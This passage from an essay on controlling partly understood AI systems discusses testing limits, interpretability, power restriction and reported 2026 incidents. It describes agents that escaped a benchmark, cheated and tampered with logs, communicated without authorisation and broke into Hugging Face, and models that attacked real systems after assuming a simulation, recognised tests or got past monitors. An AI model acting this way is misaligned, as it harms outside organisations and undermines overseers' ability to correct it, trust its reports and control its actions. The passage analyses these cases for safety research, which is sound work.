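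In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. Some engineers had hoped to shorten testing by measuring how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and projecting that improvement forward. Butler and Finelli found that this would still require excessive testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise found that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

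People nevertheless trust software to control the aircraft they fly on, partly because it has been tested and partly because engineers know what each part of the program is for and can check its logic. This supports the argument from opacity, because in this case understanding provides some of the confidence that tests cannot.

Ordinary software is a better counterexample. Rice's theorem rules out a general check on what programs will do. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people still run billions of programs every day without any guarantee of absolute safety, confident for all practical purposes that no catastrophe will follow. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because learning systems adapt. A phone app is also safe partly because it can do so little. If the coding assistant deleted 300,000 test files in a billion jobs and its owners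 had backups of them all, they might reasonably keep using it. They could not accept the same failure rate if one failure could start an epidemic.

### When the system can tell that it is being tested

The calculation assumes that the system is as likely to fail in a test as in real use. If the coding assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them, its record will look too good. Suppose it recognises 99% of the 10,000 tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 100 tests provide any information about real jobs, so the limit on its failure rate is about

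3 ÷ 100 = 3%

or 30 million failures in a billion uses. If it recognised every test, a million more would not improve the estimate at all.

Henry concludes that passing any number of tests proves nothing about a model that can recognise tests and behaves differently when it does. That is true if the model recognises every test. Any tests it fails to recognise still provide evidence, but the testers usually can't tell which ones those are. They would have to assume a rate of recognition, and the result would depend heavily on it.

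This problem can arise without deception. If the assistant deletes failing tests only in very large projects, and its makers test it only on small ones, every result will be good. Once they know that size matters, they can test it on larger projects. Testing is harder if the behaviour depends on a real opportunity to gain power. The makers would not want to give an untested system control of a bank or a power grid, so they would have to fake the opportunity, and a more capable system would be better at spotting the fake.

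Even a little knowledge of a model's internals could make tests more informative. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. If researchers could reliably use steering to suppress this recognition, their test results would tell them more about how the model behaves in real use. They would need to know that the suppression had worked, but they would not need to understand the whole model.

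### Why opacity might be especially dangerous

Dario Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI are ultimately consequences of opacity, because developers who can't explain a model's mechanisms can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Questioning a model is a poor way to detect deceit, since a deceitful model would also deceive its questioner. He compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Opacity has also made the risk hard to prove, because nobody can catch a model planning to deceive. As a result, he wrote in April 2025, some people found the theoretical arguments thoroughly convincing and others laughable.

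Amodei wants interpretability to provide a check that is independent of training. Suppose a company trains ten models, one of them deceptive, and has a scan that detects deception nine times out of ten. If the company discards every model the scan flags, the deceptive one has only a 10% chance of being kept. If it instead keeps training the flagged model until the scan finds nothing, that training may have removed the deception or produced deception that the scan misses, and the company cannot tell which from the scan. Amodei therefore says companies should be very hesitant to train models on scan results, and should not use the results too often to decide how to change the training.

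He calls total ignorance of how AI works "basically unacceptable" when the AI is highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security. He does not claim that control always requires detailed understanding. In a footnote he lists economies among the systems people understand only in principle, and says people sometimes control such systems. In April 2025 he bet strongly that within five to ten years, by 2030 to 2035, people would have a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he worried that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

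A stronger argument, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that training selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sweet foods supplied energy, and people now make sweeteners that supply almost none. Someone studying early humans could not have told a taste for sweetness from a drive to get energy, because both led to the same foods. Likewise, a difference between an AI's aims and its makers' could become visible only when the AI gains options it did not have in training.

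Yudkowsky and Soares think the most dangerous of these changes would come when an AI first becomes able to overpower humanity. Its makers could test it only before that point, and they would get no second attempt if they were wrong. This is the best argument that tests miss what matters most, because people couldn't correct a mistake in the situation they hadn't tested. The argument shows that the makers could not rule out disaster. To show that disaster is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to argue that most of the aims training might produce would lead a powerful AI to act against human survival, and opacity alone does not establish that.

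### Limiting a system's power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people can control a very capable AI without understanding it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give a system, however capable it is. Engineers already have many ways to restrict systems they don't fully trust, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to avoid AI they cannot control, because unreliable products lose money.

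The main advantage of restricting what an AI can do is that the restrictions can be simple even if the AI is complex. For example, if a coding assistant works on a copy of a project and a person approves each change, engineers need to understand only the ordinary software that protects the original files.

Locks can have faults too, and a capable system may find them before its operators do. Henry cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The people who approve an AI's work are another weakness. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and completely obedient. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Someone who approves a thousand changes a day from a system that is usually right may likewise stop making real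 decisions, even though they could still refuse a change.

Competition also makes it harder to limit an AI's power. If a company's AI works a hundred times faster than its staff can check its output, the company must either slow the AI down or check less. A rival that checks less may get ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that customers will punish frequent, visible failures, but a rare disaster may not affect sales until it happens. Their approach therefore works best where restrictions put a company at little disadvantage or regulators impose them on everyone. It becomes less secure as owners give a system more freedom.

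### Interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that people who hold this view hold behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability. Researchers can find evidence that a model is deceptive, but showing that it is not deceptive is much harder. A very capable model might learn to arrange its internal activity so that interpretability tools cannot read it.

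One commenter replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. A partial explanation would then be enough, as long as the part they kept was still useful. Nanda agreed this might help but doubted it was practical. Today's explanations may carry over parts of the original computation that nobody has noticed.

Nanda doesn't expect either approach to provide high reliability against a superintelligence without a major breakthrough. He recommends combining imperfect checks. A cheap probe of a model's internal activity might flag suspicious cases, for example, and another model could then read its chain of thought. Suppose a company has three checks and each misses one harmful act in ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three fail is

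0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But the same act may be hard for all three to detect. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses half of what remains, the chance is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

which is 25 times higher. Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could show by experiment that the versions failed independently at the very low rates required. A company that combines safety checks has the same difficulty, though the extra checks still help if they catch anything that the others miss.

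Nanda is more hopeful about systems that are powerful but not superintelligent. People may be able to control these with imperfect methods and use them to find better ones. He told 80,000 Hours that if people "get the early stages right", they can be pretty confident that such a system isn't sabotaging them. But if automated research takes AI from human level to far beyond it within a year, as some forecasters expect, people would have little time to develop better methods.

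### Whether understanding would be enough

Meteorologists can explain how a hurricane forms and predict its path, but they cannot stop it. The makers of an AI might similarly know that it was deceptive and have no reliable way to make it honest. Another commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that people might want to safely use a model they know is scheming, and that interpretability does not obviously help with this. They would still have to rely on restrictions and monitoring.

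The people operating a system also need the relevant knowledge when they make a decision. By 1986 some Soviet specialists knew that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded seconds later. Wiener's concern about speed raises the same difficulty for AI. Researchers who need a week to explain an act that takes a second cannot stop it in time, unless they have studied the mechanism beforehand and built an automatic response.

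Understanding could even make people less careful. One commenter feared that interpretability might work so well that developers would rely on it to supervise AI without solving the other problems of alignment. Because they could read a system's internal activity, they might give it much more power and end up worse off than if they had never trusted it.

Finally, people have to agree on how to act on what they learn. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that could persuade companies to slow down. The commenter who raised the use of scheming models was sceptical that evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone else. A company that found signs of deception in its best model would have to persuade its managers, and perhaps its rivals, to trust a diagram of neurons over a long record of good behaviour. Harmful acts would be more persuasive,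 but the company would be looking inside the model to prevent them.

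## How far developers have controlled systems they only partly understand

In 2026 AI models did harmful things that nobody had asked for, and their makers published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Other studies have tested how well developers can change a model's behaviour or find a hidden aim in it. This evidence lets us check each part of control on real systems: setting what a system does, noticing when it does something else, and correcting or stopping it.

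### Changing behaviour that people can measure

Developers can often train away a fault they can measure, even if they cannot explain it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken opinion) and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the trainers did not intend).

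Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. It then tried again, using what the other agents had learned. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers, and the evaluation disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

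The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed

(85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 75%

of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so that a method could not do well by fixing only one of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

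Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and none of this required anyone to know what had changed inside the models.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with a human average of 20%, but the agents' best method was only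 20% better than the best human idea.

In a test closer to how companies might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to raise the score of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on an automated audit of its behaviour, by writing training examples for it. The early version then scored 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% may overstate how much the model had improved, because Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit used to measure the improvement.

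The method needs a score to improve, so it works only for faults that somebody has thought to measure, not for rare or unknown ones. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still misaligned, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor caught them partly by reading their chains of thought, which may not work as well on later models.

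### Searching for a hidden aim

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a language model's aim without being told what it was. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), the researchers trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. For example, its training text included invented research findings that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

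Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for developers, who have their own models' parameters and training data, but discouraging for outsiders, who usually have neither. However, the planted aim may have been easier to trace than a natural one, because the training data included documents describing the flaws. An aim that grew out of reinforcement learning might leave no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find. Only one team worked without access, so its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck.

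Like other tests of behaviour, an audit reveals less if the model recognises it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI measured how often a model's reasoning considered that it might be in an evaluation. The share of responses in which this happened rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reported that the model had voiced such suspicions in about 13% of automated audits. With Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo saw so much of this that it thought its tests would reveal little about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

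These percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. They also include only suspicions a model writes down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contact with one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had run them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack.

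OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer OpenAI technical report show that the behaviour began two months earlier, during training.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | One team saw some of this activity, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp its significance |
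| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of an internal service | A security alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | | Staff investigated an outage, made repairs and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing that led to a response |
| 13 to 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July, which staff connected to Hugging Face the next day |

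Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but, as in Wiener's bottle factory, the people in charge did not see that they needed to.

OpenAI named four patterns in the models' behaviour that had contributed to the attack: reward hacking, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' adoption of one another's goals. The persistence was visible on the message board, where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up only 22% of the test (198 of 898). OpenAI also found that some forms of cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run used to produce the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

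Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so their continued attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. At least one agent had reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", which suggests that it partly understood the limits but needed a stronger reason to respect them.

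Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

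Their work gives outside support to OpenAI's account of that week but provides less evidence about where the behaviour came from. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the training in May and June. METR has since argued that outside investigators need much more access, including, according to The Decoder, the ability to run the models, interview staff, and search training data for similar behaviour.

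Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, sometimes cautiously. This fits the other accounts, in which the agents were trying to succeed on a test. It also shows that a model can do serious damage without a hostile aim.

### Separating misconfiguration from misalignment

OpenAI's barriers had unknown security flaws, and its staff missed warnings. Better engineering and clearer procedures could fix both problems without anyone understanding the models better. But the agents also exploited the flaws, which is a different kind of failure. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

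In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models attacked real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

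The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* stresses the misconfiguration and says that no model decided to break out. Anthropic leaned towards a similar view in July, when it disclosed the first three incidents and called them closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that explanation because it had relied too much on the models' statements that everything around them was simulated.

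Anthropic changed its mind after replaying the incidents from various points with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although they made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm. Only unmistakable evidence made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

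The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, apparently showing good judgement, but it continued in most replays.

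Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test of its own, and that the model still took unauthorised actions online. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests therefore made the model's actions there possible but does not explain why it took them.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, and its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also tested new monitors on the records of the three incidents. Some monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

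In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. This may be real progress, but the newer models did harm only after stating, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation. Such a test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

### Smaller failures in October

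Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted real forms, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that these actions had little real-world effect.

Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one, a research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited sharing personal information but did not mention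 submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

| Incident | Ordinary fault | What the model contributed | How long the developer took to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Security flaws and missed warnings | Cheating, persistence and unauthorised cooperation | 9 days from the break-in |
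| Anthropic's four cybersecurity tests | Internet access left open | Recklessness and, in some cases, biased reading of the evidence | About seven months for the earliest |
| The false police tip | Instructions that did not forbid submitting forms | An invented witness statement | 72 days |

In each case the developer found it easier to stop the behaviour than to notice it. Anthropic says it halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. By then it could not control some of the effects, because other people's computers had already installed the malicious program.

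Ordinary restrictions might have prevented much of this. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. But OpenAI's agents got past barriers that were in place. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

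### Why ordinary use looks safer

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models for ordinary work without incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Most requests do not call for attacking a computer, and the public versions have safeguards that developers remove for some tests. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

How rare the behaviour looks depends on what one counts. After the first disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million records from its tests, training and other internal work, and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs:

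481,000,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 69 million records per harmful run

But most of those records gave the model no task of this kind and no access to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six harmful runs:

141,000 ÷ 6 = 23,500 records per harmful run

The second rate, about 3,000 times higher, is the better guide to what happens when a capable model has both a reason and the means to attack. The first is closer to everyday experience, but everyday conditions may come to resemble the tests as companies give agents more freedom in ordinary work.

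The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. The rating is the company's own judgement, and its audits had not predicted the summer's incidents.

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI responded to the attack by locking away the research model's parameters, delaying its largest training runs and spending more on monitoring. In August it announced it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 20 September another agent got around a limit on internet access during training, and OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A week later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October,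 because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the better examples of control without full understanding. OpenAI noticed a fault before release and acted on it, at a commercial cost. The two-week pause did less. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it normally grows over two weeks by a factor of

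2^(14 ÷ 122) ≈ 1.08

so the pause held back about 8% of growth. Anthropic needed about six weeks after its first disclosure to work out that it had misread its own incidents.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the July tests would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet. Agents had disproved that claim by 26 May, so anyone responsible for the case would have had a clear reason to stop. They would not have needed to know why the agents behaved as they did, but the people who saw the evidence would have had to tell the people who relied on the claim. A safety case that depends on a model's good character is much harder to make, since neither audits nor the model's own statements had given a reliable picture of Mythos 5.

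On 9 October the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and to fix the problems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### The argument over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they improve their models, and that governments cooperate on the same goal. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The main argument for slowing down is that methods for testing and controlling models are improving more slowly than the models. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes that argument more urgent and shows that Anthropic had not slowed down on its own.

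Opponents of a pause reply that rivals would catch up. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. A company that paused alone might lose its lead, and with it some of its influence over how others build AI, without making the world much safer. This objection is strong against a pause by one company but weaker against a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify. For such a slowdown, governments that do not trust one another would have to agree.

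A slowdown could also delay safety research that depends on advanced models. Chen and colleagues needed Claude Opus 4.8 to run their automated researchers, and a less capable model might have found worse methods. But during a slowdown, researchers could study the models that companies already have and only partly understand.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Such delays protect the public from faults that a company finds before release, but they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it were running in OpenAI's internal tests, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release.
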